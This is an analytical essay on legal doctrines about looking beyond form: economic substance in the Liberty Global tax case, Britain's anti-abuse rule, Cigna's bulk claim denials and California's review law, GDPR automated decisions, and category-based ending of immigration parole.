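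The Tenth Circuit rejected the company's argument by two votes to one on 21 April 2026. The majority held that the whole of Project Soy was the transaction. The steps took four days and had a single aim, and the company had admitted that it probably would not have taken the first three if it had not been planning the sale. An admission like that would also be strong evidence that the steps met the mutual interdependence test. The government had also raised the step transaction doctrine, but the district court did not rule on it.

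The majority also argued that if one ordinary step could protect a whole scheme, tax advisers would put an ordinary step in every future scheme. This seems to be its best argument. Nearly any complicated arrangement involves forming a company or choosing between debt and shares, so a court that exempted plans on that basis would have few plans left to apply the doctrine to.

However, the court disregarded only the three steps of Project Soy that created the earnings, and kept the sale that produced the taxable gain. Liberty Global argued on appeal that the doctrine had to apply to all four steps or to none, but the court declined to consider this because the company had not raised it earlier. The question is a fair one for a future taxpayer to raise in time, since disregarding all four steps would leave no sale to tax.

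Judge Allison Eid dissented, mainly over the word "relevant". The district court had held that the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction fails the two conditions, and she objected that this makes the word redundant. The majority called the issue a red herring. It said that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit Congress did not intend, and that Project Soy was plainly such a case.

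Eid would have asked more narrowly whether each provision the company used depends on economic facts or offers a choice of form or timing. If a provision depends on economic facts, such as whether someone suffered a "loss" or owed a real debt, a court may check whether those facts are genuine. If it offers a choice, the taxpayer may choose for tax reasons, as when an investor sells shares on the last day of the year purely to claim the loss. Eid put the date of the Telenet sale in this second group. She pointed out that the government would have taxed the new earnings if the sale had taken place on the last day of the tax year, and said it could not call the same earnings artificial just because the sale took place on 28 December.

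That last point is good, and the majority does not really answer it. But it shows that the earnings were real enough to tax, and the company wanted to deduct them without being taxed on them. A judge can see this mismatch only by considering the earnings and the sale together.

The two opinions also read *Gregory* differently. The majority thinks Gregory lost even though she followed the terms of the statute. Eid thinks she lost because she had not carried out a genuine "reorganization" and so had not met those terms. As a result, a judge who starts from the purpose of the law will want to see the whole plan, while one who starts from the words of each provision can consider the steps one at a time. Eid acknowledges that it "might make sense" to look at Project Soy as a whole under the majority's test.

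### No penalty in Liberty Global's case

Law firms disagree about whether the company had to pay a penalty on top of the tax. Proskauer reports that the court imposed a 40% penalty. According to Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026), the IRS never asked for one. Covington had filed a brief in the case for two business groups.

The opinion supports Covington's account. Neither the majority nor the dissent mentions a penalty, and the judgment only denies Liberty Global its deduction. The company had brought the case to recover tax it had already paid.

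Penalties could matter more in later cases. *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (Federal Tax Procedure Blog, 2026), which supports the majority's decision, argues that a plan of this kind should incur the penalty even if section 7701(o) is not relevant to it. The penalty also covers transactions that fail "any similar rule of law", and the post treats the older, judge-made doctrine as such a rule.

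### The conflict with the Tax Court

Five months before the Tenth Circuit ruled, the U.S. Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS nationwide, took a view closer to Eid's in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). The case involved a couple who had deducted payments to purported insurance companies. The court held that whether the doctrine is relevant is a separate question, which a court must decide before applying the two conditions. The judges were unanimous and thought that "Congress could hardly have been clearer", according to Neumann, Vo and colleagues in *U.S. Tax Court Holds that § 7701(o) Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination*.

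The additional question did not help the Patels, because the Tax Court looked at how earlier courts had treated similar deductions and found the doctrine relevant. It upheld a 40% penalty. It also held that a taxpayer who wants the lower penalty must disclose the transaction when filing the return, as Tax Controversy 360's *Tax Court confirms codified economic substance doctrine requires threshold relevancy determination* (2025) reports. In May 2026, the court allowed 40% penalties against the owner of a metal coating business with a similar insurance arrangement, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Microcaptive Case Warrants Harsher Tax Penalties, Court Says* (2026).

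In June, Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling would confuse taxpayers generally (Bloomberg Tax, *Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal*, 2026). The court refused on 17 August, in an order also titled *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). Only three of the twelve judges voted to rehear the case. Eid, writing for those three, cited *Patel* to support her reading. Only the Supreme Court could then reverse the decision.

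For now, the law depends on where a taxpayer is based. The Tax Court follows the appeals court that would hear the case, so it must apply *Liberty Global* to a company in Denver but can apply *Patel* to one in Chicago unless the appeals court there has ruled otherwise. It is hard to say how often this will change the result, since both courts consider relevance in some form and both taxpayers lost.

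### Whether people can know the tax in advance

The main objection to judging steps together is that people are entitled to arrange their affairs by the written rules, and need to know how they will be taxed before they act. Business groups made this objection in supporting Liberty Global's request for a rehearing. Crowell's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* summarises their complaint that the ruling gives the IRS a "blank check" to challenge routine transactions. The National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Liberty Global Decision Needs Full Attention of Tenth Circuit* adds that many innocent decisions are made partly for tax reasons.

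People delay selling shares until January, pay into pensions in March and choose one type of company over another to save tax, sometimes for no other reason, and no court objects. If saving tax were enough to condemn a transaction, the government could cancel incentives that Congress deliberately created. The majority tries to prevent this by limiting the doctrine to benefits that Congress did not intend, but then a taxpayer has to work out what Congress intended. Proskauer notes that the opinion gives little help with this, because Liberty Global did not seriously contest the point on appeal.

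The objection is much weaker in Liberty Global's case. The company identified the mismatch, named it and went through sixteen versions of the plan. Before finishing, it knew that the Treasury might close the loophole retroactively, and it paid the tax on its first return. Its position was uncertain because it chose to rely on an apparent mistake in a new law, a risk that someone setting up a company to sell bread doesn't take.

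Literal rules would not give everyone certainty either. The committee report that accompanied the 2010 legislation points out that a system made only of rules cannot provide for every transaction that someone might devise. Each new provision interacts with thousands of older ones, and advisers look for combinations that nobody foresaw, as AI models now can too. If courts always applied the rules literally, Congress could not predict how much tax its own law would raise, even though taxpayers with good advisers would be sure of what they owed.

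The amount a taxpayer stands to lose by guessing wrong also matters. Without a penalty, a taxpayer whose plan fails pays the tax that the plan was meant to avoid, with interest, and loses the advisers' fees. That seems a tolerable risk for someone whose steps had no purpose except avoiding tax. A 40% penalty with no defence of good faith is harder to justify when federal judges disagree about what triggers it, and disclosure only halves the penalty. The certainty objection is therefore a better argument for lighter penalties, at least in borderline cases, than for judging every step separately.

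### Britain's double test of reasonableness

British judges reached a similar position later. W.T. Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain by selling land, and bought a ready-made scheme to cancel it. It bought another company and made it two loans, on terms that let one loan gain value while the shares in the borrower lost about as much. The designers expected the gain on the loan to be exempt and the loss on the shares to be deductible. In 1981 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, looked at the scheme as a whole and found neither a gain nor a loss, because the steps together had left Ramsay's finances unchanged apart from the fees.

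Under the *Ramsay principle*, a court reads a tax provision in light of its purpose and applies it to the facts viewed realistically. If the steps were planned as a whole, the court can consider them as one. The principle has limits. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to join an early transfer of shares to a later sale, because the sale was still uncertain when the shares were transferred. In 2001 it allowed a company to deduct interest paid with money borrowed from the same lender, because the payment really had discharged the debt.

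Ramsay is a way of interpreting particular provisions, which makes it closer to Eid's approach than to the majority's. It therefore does not stop a scheme that still falls within a provision after judges have considered the provision's purpose. In 2013 Parliament added a *general anti-abuse rule* for such cases, which lets officials cancel a tax advantage if the arrangement was abusive and one of its main purposes was to obtain a tax advantage.

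Under the *double reasonableness* test, an arrangement is abusive if entering into it "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action". A judge who finds a scheme unreasonable must also ask whether other people could reasonably think it reasonable. If they could, the scheme is not abusive. For example, if half of a group of sensible tax advisers consider a plan acceptable and the other half consider it outrageous, the plan is probably not abusive. It probably is abusive if none of them can defend it except by pointing to the wording of the law.

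Parliament listed factors to consider, including whether the result fits the policy behind the tax provisions, whether the steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the plan exploits a shortcoming in the law. If the tax authority had accepted a practice before, that counts in the taxpayer's favour. A plan like Project Soy would be hard to justify under this list, given its $4 purchase and its sale three days before the year-end, though its defenders could cite a federal appeal judge who thought the law allowed it.

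The British rule also has procedural protections that section 7701(o) lacks. The tax authority has to prove that an arrangement is abusive. Before it can cancel the tax advantage, it normally has to consult an independent panel of people with experience of tax and business. The panel's opinion isn't binding, but a court must take it into account, and the panel publishes anonymised versions so that others can see which arrangements it considers reasonable. In its first opinion, in 2017, the panel did not consider a scheme to reward employees in gold bullion a reasonable course of action. The IRS used to require a senior official's approval before an examiner could raise economic substance, but it relaxed this requirement in 2022.

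Britain is gentler in some respects, but a taxpayer who loses under its general anti-abuse rule can owe a penalty of 60% of the tax. A penalty that high is easier to defend there because it applies only to plans that nobody could reasonably support. Because the rule leaves a wide margin, some fairly artificial plans pass, and the tax authority has to challenge those under Ramsay or under narrower rules for particular taxes.

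## Health insurance claims denied in batches

Patients have accused Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, of having its doctors deny claims in batches without examining them. A federal court in California is hearing their case.

American insurers generally pay only for care that is *medically necessary*, which means roughly that the patient's condition justifies it. Under section 1367.01(e) of California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may deny or change a request for care because it isn't medically necessary. The section doesn't specify how long the reviewer must spend or which records the reviewer must read. According to the patients, Cigna also promises in its plans that a "Medical Director", a doctor who works for the company, will make the decision.

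### Two accounts of PxDx

The two sides agree on how the process starts. After treating a patient, a doctor's office sends Cigna a bill with one code for the procedure and others for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compares the codes with a list of the diagnoses that justify each procedure. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who can sign a denial.

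They disagree about what the medical director does next. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated PxDx with The Capitol Forum in March 2023, using internal documents and interviews with former employees. It reported that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients cite these figures in Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), which accuses Cigna of evading the individual review that the law requires.

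Cigna says it sends each mismatched claim to a physician for individual review, with no more than 50 sent at a time, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*. In *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed by lawyers for both sides, Cigna says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim". Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another.

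Cigna also says that the stakes are low. It uses PxDx for about 50 inexpensive procedures, such as chemical peels and vitamin D tests, and pays 94% of the claims automatically. A doctor whose claim is denied can resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. The review happens after treatment, so it doesn't prevent anyone from getting care. Cigna (2023) says that most patients owe nothing extra, because doctors in its network shouldn't bill them for the unpaid amount. These are reasonable points about the harm from a typical denial, but they don't show that a doctor considered the claim.

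The percentages are also consistent with a very large number of denials. If doctors denied every claim that the software didn't pay, 300,000 denials would be 6% of about 5 million claims. Cigna says PxDx denials are less than 1% of all the claims it receives, which could also be true if it received more than 30 million in those two months.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an algorithm, though it admitted using the process to determine whether some services are medically necessary. A fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense, if a very simple one. The label makes little difference, however, because California's rule excludes any decision-maker without a medical licence, whether it is a neural network or a printed list.

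### Who decided to stop paying for a nerve test

In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test of the autonomic nervous system to the PxDx list. The test costs a few hundred dollars and helps doctors find nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. At the time, the company paid every claim for it without looking at the file. Cigna added the test after officials estimated, according to an internal presentation that ProPublica obtained, that the change would add more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

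This decision covered a whole category of claims and was made before any of the affected patients had filed one. It may have been medically sound, since Cigna would still pay for the test for some conditions. But the doctors who later signed the denials were mostly applying a choice that other people had made.

Cigna wanted the doctors' part to be quick because full reviews cost too much for small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that the usual process for denying a claim, in which a nurse and then a doctor read it, could cost a few hundred dollars. An insurer that spends $300 to avoid paying $135 loses money, so Cigna paid most small claims without question until PxDx made it worthwhile to deny them. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who led the team that created the system, said that requiring doctors to review each rejection manually would be an "administrative hassle" and mean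 hiring many more of them.

He has a point that if a test is useless for most patients, reviewing every bill by hand only adds to the cost of insurance. But California requires a doctor's judgement for these denials, and the savings depend on doctors exercising very little of it.

### What the hours add up to

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. Several doctors shared that work over two months. One of them reportedly denied about 60,000 claims in a single month, which would take 20 hours at the same pace. At five minutes each, they would have taken 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 31 full-time doctors.

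Cigna disputes the average, but the monthly count alone implies that each review was brief. A doctor who spends 160 hours a month only on reviewing claims has at most 9.6 seconds for each of 60,000 claims. This calculation depends on the count, which ProPublica took from an internal spreadsheet. Former Cigna doctors said that the spreadsheet's figures were total denials. Cigna didn't respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the figures, and in its answer to the lawsuit it denies the allegation about 300,000 denials.

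The same check works for any reviewer. If a reviewer has H hours to decide N cases, and a proper review of one case takes at least m hours, the reviewer can have properly examined at most H ÷ m cases. At least N − H ÷ m cases therefore did not get a proper review. The table shows this calculation for 60,000 claims and 160 hours.

| Shortest adequate review | Most claims one doctor could review | Share of the 60,000 |
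|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 57,600 | 96% |
| 1 minute | 9,600 | 16% |
| 5 minutes | 1,920 | 3% |

The result depends heavily on m, which is what the two sides disagree about. If a doctor only has to confirm that two codes don't match, 10 seconds may be enough, and the count is almost feasible. If the doctor has to read the patient's history, even five minutes is short. A regulator using this check should therefore first decide what the reviewer has to look at, then time a few people doing it.

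Averages can also hide differences between cases. A doctor with 20 hours could have spent two minutes on each of 600 difficult claims and no time on the other 59,400.

A patient can't see any of this from a single denial letter. Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland doctor insured through his employer, received one after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test on the grounds that it was not medically necessary. A medical director had signed the letter, which could have looked the same if he or she had studied the claim for an hour. Van Terheyden suspected from the vague wording that nobody had taken much care, but he couldn't have known that the director had denied about 60,000 claims in a month, because only Cigna had the totals.

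The totals can't show whether van Terheyden's denial was wrong, because a decision can be right or wrong whether or not a doctor reviewed it carefully. He had to contest the decision to find out. Another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although a deficiency is hard to document without a test. An independent reviewer then found that the test had been justified because it confirmed that he had a deficiency, and Cigna eventually paid.

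One reversal doesn't show how often the other denials were wrong, and appeals in general are a poor guide. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, and those who do may have unusually strong cases or be unusually persistent. To estimate the error rate, independent doctors would have to review the files for a random sample of denials, including those of patients who never complained.

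### The lawsuit over the medical director's role

The patients sued in July 2023, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, and numbered six by the time the court ruled on Cigna's motion to dismiss. They claimed under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, that Cigna owed them benefits and had breached its duty to follow the plans' terms. They also claimed that Cigna had broken California's unfair competition law by ignoring section 1367.01(e).

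In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), issued on 31 March, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that three of the patients lacked standing to challenge the PxDx process. This meant that it hadn't caused the harm they complained of. PxDx had apparently never been used on the claims of the three, Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow. Cigna had said so early on, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. Cigna gave the court a sworn statement from one of its medical officers, who explained that every PxDx denial produces a particular kind of letter. The company had no such letters for the three patients, and they offered no evidence to the contrary.

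Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, was one of the three. Cigna had denied her claim for an ultrasound, and she mistakenly assumed that it had used PxDx. The mistake was understandable because she could see only her own letter.

All six plaintiffs lost the claim for unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas could continue with the claim that Cigna had breached its duty. Cigna responded that it had kept its promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx to deny claims. Drozd said this reading of "medical director" would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He rejected it because it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even if Cigna had wide discretion to interpret the plan.

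Dababneh and Abbas could also continue with the claim under California law, but Rentsch had brought his too late. Drozd thought that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request couldn't oversee the software, let alone make the decision. He also held that the federal law ERISA didn't block the claim. ERISA overrides many state laws on employee benefits but exempts those that regulate insurance. Section 1367.01(e) regulates insurance because Californians can no longer accept software-only review in exchange for a lower premium.

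A judge deciding a motion to dismiss mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish that Cigna did any of this. Drozd's reading of "medical director" will matter a great deal if the patients can prove what the doctors did, but much less if Cigna shows that the doctors considered each claim.

Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when their lawyers filed *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and lawyers had questioned several of its witnesses. Under the proposed timetable, the plaintiffs would ask the court by 29 October to let them represent everyone in the same position, and Cigna would reply in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial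 for 30 November 2027. A similar case against Cigna is under way in Connecticut.

The request to represent a whole class is slightly awkward for both sides. The patients complain that Cigna didn't treat them as individuals, but they want the court to consider their claims together. Cigna defends a standard process, but says the claims vary too much for a court to judge as a group, since each service has its own coverage policy and only some patients appealed.

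Each argument fits a different question. The court would need a patient's records to decide whether Cigna owed that patient $350. To decide whether Cigna's doctors reviewed claims at all, it would need to examine a process they used thousands of times. If the court insisted on examining every patient's case separately, few people would sue over a few hundred dollars, and perhaps no one would ever examine the process.

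### California's new law and the Medicare rule

California responded to automated denials with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect on 1 January 2025. Its author, Josh Becker, wanted to stop insurers from relying solely on AI to deny claims, according to Palo Alto Online's *Becker bill targets use of AI in denying health claims*. State law already required physician involvement, so the bill added rules on what software may do and what the physician has to consider.

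Under California's SB 1120, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (quoted by the law firm Proskauer, 2024). A licensed professional must make that decision by reviewing and considering the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, the patient's clinical history. The decision can't rest solely on data about a group of patients (Law360, *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*). A wilful violation is a crime for health plans licensed by the state's managed care department (California Legislature, *SB-1120 Health care coverage*, 2024).

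The bill applies to any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool", so Cigna couldn't avoid it by calling PxDx simple sorting technology. It also appears to cover reviews after treatment, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. A doctor who sees only billing codes and a coverage policy would have trouble showing that they considered the patient's circumstances. Cigna could reply that the diagnosis code contains the only relevant circumstance for a vitamin D test.

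The law sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many claims a doctor may decide in a day, so regulators still have to establish whether the doctor really considered the claims. It also generally doesn't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, because ERISA shields those plans from state insurance law. Most Americans with insurance through an employer are in such plans.

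The federal government has a similar rule for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public insurance programme for older and disabled people. Since January 2024, section 422.101(c) of the Medicare regulations has required these insurers to base decisions about medical necessity on factors including the patient's medical history, the doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. A separate section requires a physician or another professional with suitable expertise to review any denial proposed on medical grounds.

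The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs the programme, explained in a February 2024 memo how this applies to software. An insurer may use an algorithm to help with a decision. But if the algorithm predicts that patients of a certain kind need 14 days in a nursing home, the insurer can't stop paying on day 14 for that reason alone and has to check the individual patient's condition.

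Requiring a doctor to consult particular information is probably more useful than requiring a particular signature. An auditor can check whether a doctor opened the clinical notes, because computer systems usually record it, but it is much harder to establish whether the doctor thought about them.

### When a credit score is the decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the person has explicitly agreed to. Even then, the person can normally ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

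An obvious response to the word "solely" is to add a human at the end. The European Court of Justice dealt with a version of this in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, the agency gave only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it had made no decision, since it was the lender that refused the loan.

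The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. If the law counted only the final refusal as a decision, the applicant would be left without an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would have no duty to give one and the lender, which hadn't calculated the score, couldn't.

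This is a practical way to identify the real decision, because a court can compare the scores with the outcomes without having to establish what a loan officer was thinking. If the lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores, the officer plays a small part, however carefully they fill in the form. The judgment doesn't specify how strong the scores' influence has to be, so a lender that refuses 70 of every 100 can still dispute whether it is strong enough.

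Cigna says its doctors can disagree with PxDx, and it should have records of how often they do. ProPublica couldn't establish how many of the claims that went through the system were denied. If doctors almost never approve a claim that the software has flagged, the flag would count as the decision under the European court's reasoning, although GDPR doesn't govern Cigna's American claims.

However, doctors might agree with PxDx 99% of the time because it is right 99% of the time, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that they are denying claims without reading them. A supervisor can test this by adding some claims that the software has wrongly flagged. If the doctors approve 45 of 50 such claims for payment, they are reading them. If they deny all 50, their agreement with the software on other claims is little evidence that it is right.

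### What makes a human sign-off real

More time helps a reviewer only if they also have information that could change the decision. By the time a claim reaches a doctor, PxDx has already compared the procedure code with the diagnosis code. A doctor who compares them again may catch a software fault, but can't discover that the patient has a condition the bill didn't mention. Van Terheyden's test result was in his medical records, so a doctor who spent ten minutes looking at the codes would still have missed it.

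The reviewer also has to be free to disagree. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes Debby Day, who was a medical director at Cigna for nearly 15 years. She closely read the records of cases that nurses had flagged for denial or weren't sure about. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but a nurse had listed the mother as the patient. Day corrected the mistake, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job.

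According to Rucker and Armstrong, Cigna tracked how long its doctors spent on their decisions. Day's account suggests that her managers used these records to find reviews that took too long, though a regulator could also use them to find reviews too short to be real. An insurer that wants careful decisions shouldn't rank its doctors by speed alone, because doctors who open every file will rank last.

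European data protection authorities gave similar advice in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22. They warned that a company can't avoid the article by fabricating human involvement, and said that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. These conditions matter wherever people approve a machine's proposals in bulk, including actions proposed by AI agents.

Some denials may be better issued without a doctor's signature. A doctor adds little to the review of a claim that fails because of a missing code, and the doctor's name on the letter may persuade a patient that an appeal is pointless. Medicare's public programme automatically refuses wrongly coded claims, though ProPublica notes that it doesn't reject them on medical grounds. If California allowed it, an insurer could automatically refuse claims for cheap tests, provided that it told patients that software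 had refused the claim and let a doctor reconsider it on request.

The careful medical review would then apply to the list itself. Independent doctors could spend a week deciding whether the nerve test belongs there and for which conditions, and publish their reasons. That would probably protect patients better than 17,800 signatures a year at about a second each. The list would still fail a patient with an unusual condition nobody had considered, so appeals would have to be easy enough that many more than 5% of people with a good case used them.

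## Immigration parole granted and ended by category

A federal immigration statute lets the government grant a status called *parole* "only on a case-by-case basis", much as California makes a doctor responsible for each insurance claim denied on medical grounds. The Biden administration gave parole to about 532,000 people from four countries, and the Trump administration accused it of granting parole by category. In March 2025 the Trump administration ended the remaining grants with a single notice, and the people who lost their status accused it of ending parole by category.

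### Hearings for individuals, rules for everyone

American courts have long distinguished between deciding about particular people and making a rule for everybody. The distinction comes from two Colorado tax cases. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and divided the cost among the owners of nearby land. The owners could object in writing, but the city gave them no chance to argue their case. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to a hearing where they could present arguments and, if necessary, evidence.

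In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), Colorado officials raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40%. An owner complained that nobody had heard its objections, but lost the case. Justice Holmes wrote that when a rule applies to more than a few people, they can't all have a direct voice in making it, and that they are protected by their power over the officials who make it. In practice, that power is mostly the vote. Holmes distinguished *Londoner* as a case about a small number of people, each affected on individual grounds.

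A hearing is also more useful when a decision rests on individual grounds. A landowner in the first case might have told the city that the new street drained into her cellar, which officials couldn't have known. In the second case, most owners could only have said that 40% was too much. Holmes admitted that the increase might be unjust to someone whose property was already valued in full, but thought that government couldn't function if every such person had a right to be heard.

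This gives officials a reason to act by category. They may have to hold 10,000 hearings if they raise the valuations of 10,000 houses one at a time, but none if they raise them all by the same percentage. They often have better reasons for a general rule, such as treating neighbours alike. But Holmes's political safeguard is weak for people on immigration parole, because they can't vote.

### Half a million grants and one notice

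Immigration parole lets a noncitizen live in the United States temporarily, and usually work, without formal admission. The Secretary of Homeland Security may grant it case by case for "urgent humanitarian reasons or significant public benefit" under 8 U.S.C. 1182(d)(5)(A). Under a later clause, a person's parole ends when its purposes, "in the opinion of the Secretary", have been served.

Presidents used parole for large groups well before the statute included the words "case-by-case." Eisenhower paroled more than 30,000 Hungarians after the 1956 uprising, and Kennedy paroled 15,000 Chinese immigrants in 1962, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit in *Doe v. Noem* (2025). Congress added the phrase in 1996, after a House report criticized officials for using parole to admit "entire categories of aliens" who didn't otherwise qualify to enter.

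The Biden administration opened a parole programme for Venezuelans in October 2022 and programmes for Cubans, Haitians and Nicaraguans three months later. Parole lasted up to two years. Each applicant needed a supporter in the United States, had to pass security checks, and had to show an official that parole was warranted. So the government considered each person, but largely to see whether they fitted a general policy. It justified all four programmes with the same list of benefits to the public, such as reducing illegal crossings, and explained the humanitarian need in a short paragraph for each country.

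On President Trump's first day back in office, Acting Secretary Benjamin Huffman issued a memo rejecting this approach. He wrote that the statute does not authorise programmes that make people presumptively eligible under "some set of broadly applicable criteria". On 25 March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a notice that all remaining grants under the four programmes would end on 24 April unless the Secretary made "an individual determination to the contrary".

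DHS could have let the grants expire, since the last of them would have run out by January 2027. It decided not to because it believed that people who had been in the country for two years would no longer be subject to *expedited removal*, a fast form of deportation, and would need full proceedings in crowded immigration courts. Its reasoning depended on how to read another statute, which restricts expedited removal to people who have not "been admitted or paroled". DHS said this protects only people who still have parole. The plaintiffs said it protects anyone who has ever had parole, in which case ending parole early would not let DHS use expedited removal.

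### Two readings of the same sentence

The parolees sued, and on 14 April Judge Indira Talwani blocked the early terminations. She found it likely that DHS had to end parole individually (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, *Memorandum & Order Granting in Part Plaintiffs' Emergency Motion for a Stay*, 2025). She noted that the statute uses the singular throughout, including in the clause on ending parole, which refers to "such parole", "the alien" and "his case".

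She also argued, on practical grounds, that an official may have granted someone parole for purposes that didn't apply to others in the programme, and that nobody can tell whether those purposes have been served without looking at that person's case. Suppose a Haitian woman received parole partly so that she could care for a sister recovering from surgery. If officials found that the programme had failed to reduce border crossings, they still wouldn't know whether the sister needed care.

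The government cited a 2009 decision in which a court had declined to apply the requirements for granting parole to ending it. Talwani replied that officials in that case had made an individual decision, because they had paroled the man to get travel documents and he had already obtained some. She suggested that the lack of precedents for her reading might mean that DHS had always ended parole one person at a time.

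Solicitor General D. John Sauer asked the Supreme Court to suspend her order, and it did so on 30 May. The court's one-paragraph order didn't address the merits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Termination of Migrant Protections Gets First Appeals Test*. More than 400,000 people lost their legal status at once, according to *Svitlana Doe v. Noem*, a page by Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The appeal court's decision in September made no immediate difference to them.

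The First Circuit sided with the government on 12 September, mainly because Congress put "case-by-case" in the clause about granting parole but not in the clause about ending it. Courts normally assume that such a difference is deliberate. The court gave little weight to the singular wording because, under the Dictionary Act, singular words in federal statutes normally include the plural. In *Application to Stay the Order Issued by the United States District Court*, Sauer had also argued that if the singular were enough to require individual decisions, Congress would have had no reason to insert "case-by-case" in 1996. The legislative history also helped the government, since the House report criticized grants of parole but not endings.

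These are good arguments, and the one about the missing words is probably the best on either side. It isn't conclusive, because "such parole" refers back to a grant that an official had to make case by case, so the purposes of "such parole" could mean the purposes for which this particular person received it.

The court's other argument is less convincing. It reasoned that to grant parole, the government must have a policy that parole would serve and find that the applicant fits it. Once the government gives up the policy, it needs "no individualized determination" to know whose parole no longer serves it. That reasoning works for a public benefit such as fewer illegal crossings, which can be judged once for everyone. It works less well for humanitarian reasons, which can remain urgent for one person after they have ended for another.

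The judges acknowledged that DHS's treatment of the humanitarian reasons was "somewhat conclusory", but accepted it partly because the Biden administration's original explanation had been just as brief. That brevity is a fair criticism of the programmes, because when an administration justifies thousands of grants with one paragraph about a country, the next administration can easily dismiss them just as briefly.

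The ruling assessed the plaintiffs' chances of success, so it didn't settle the statute's meaning. The judges thought both readings of the expedited removal law were plausible, which was enough to defeat the claim that DHS had made a clear legal error. They didn't decide whether courts may review such decisions at all, and they left the plaintiffs' due process claim for later.

### Whether "case by case" forbids general criteria

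Sauer also argued that even if DHS had to end parole case by case, it could still apply general criteria. The Supreme Court had approved that approach in *American Hospital Association v. NLRB* (1991). A statute required the National Labor Relations Board to decide "in each case" which employees should bargain together. The board adopted standard groups, such as nurses and doctors, for most hospitals, and the Court upheld them. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Court also let officials use a table to decide whether suitable jobs existed for people claiming disability benefits, though the officials still had to establish each claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity.

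"Case by case" therefore doesn't forbid general criteria, and the rule would be worse if it did, because two officials could easily give opposite answers to applicants in the same position. However, this reasoning supports the Biden programmes at least as well as it supports the notice that ended them. Huffman had objected to the programmes because they used "broadly applicable criteria", but Sauer told the Supreme Court that such criteria were routine.

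A more useful test is whether facts about the individual could change the result and whether an official looked at them. The grants pass on security and sponsorship, because officials could turn away an applicant with a criminal record or no supporter. They do less well on humanitarian need, which the programmes described country by country. The March notice mostly fails, because membership of the group was enough to end someone's parole. The Secretary could make exceptions, but the district court found that the notice provided no individual review of humanitarian concerns. The failure matters legally only if the case-by-case rule applies to ending parole, and the First Circuit thought it probably doesn't.

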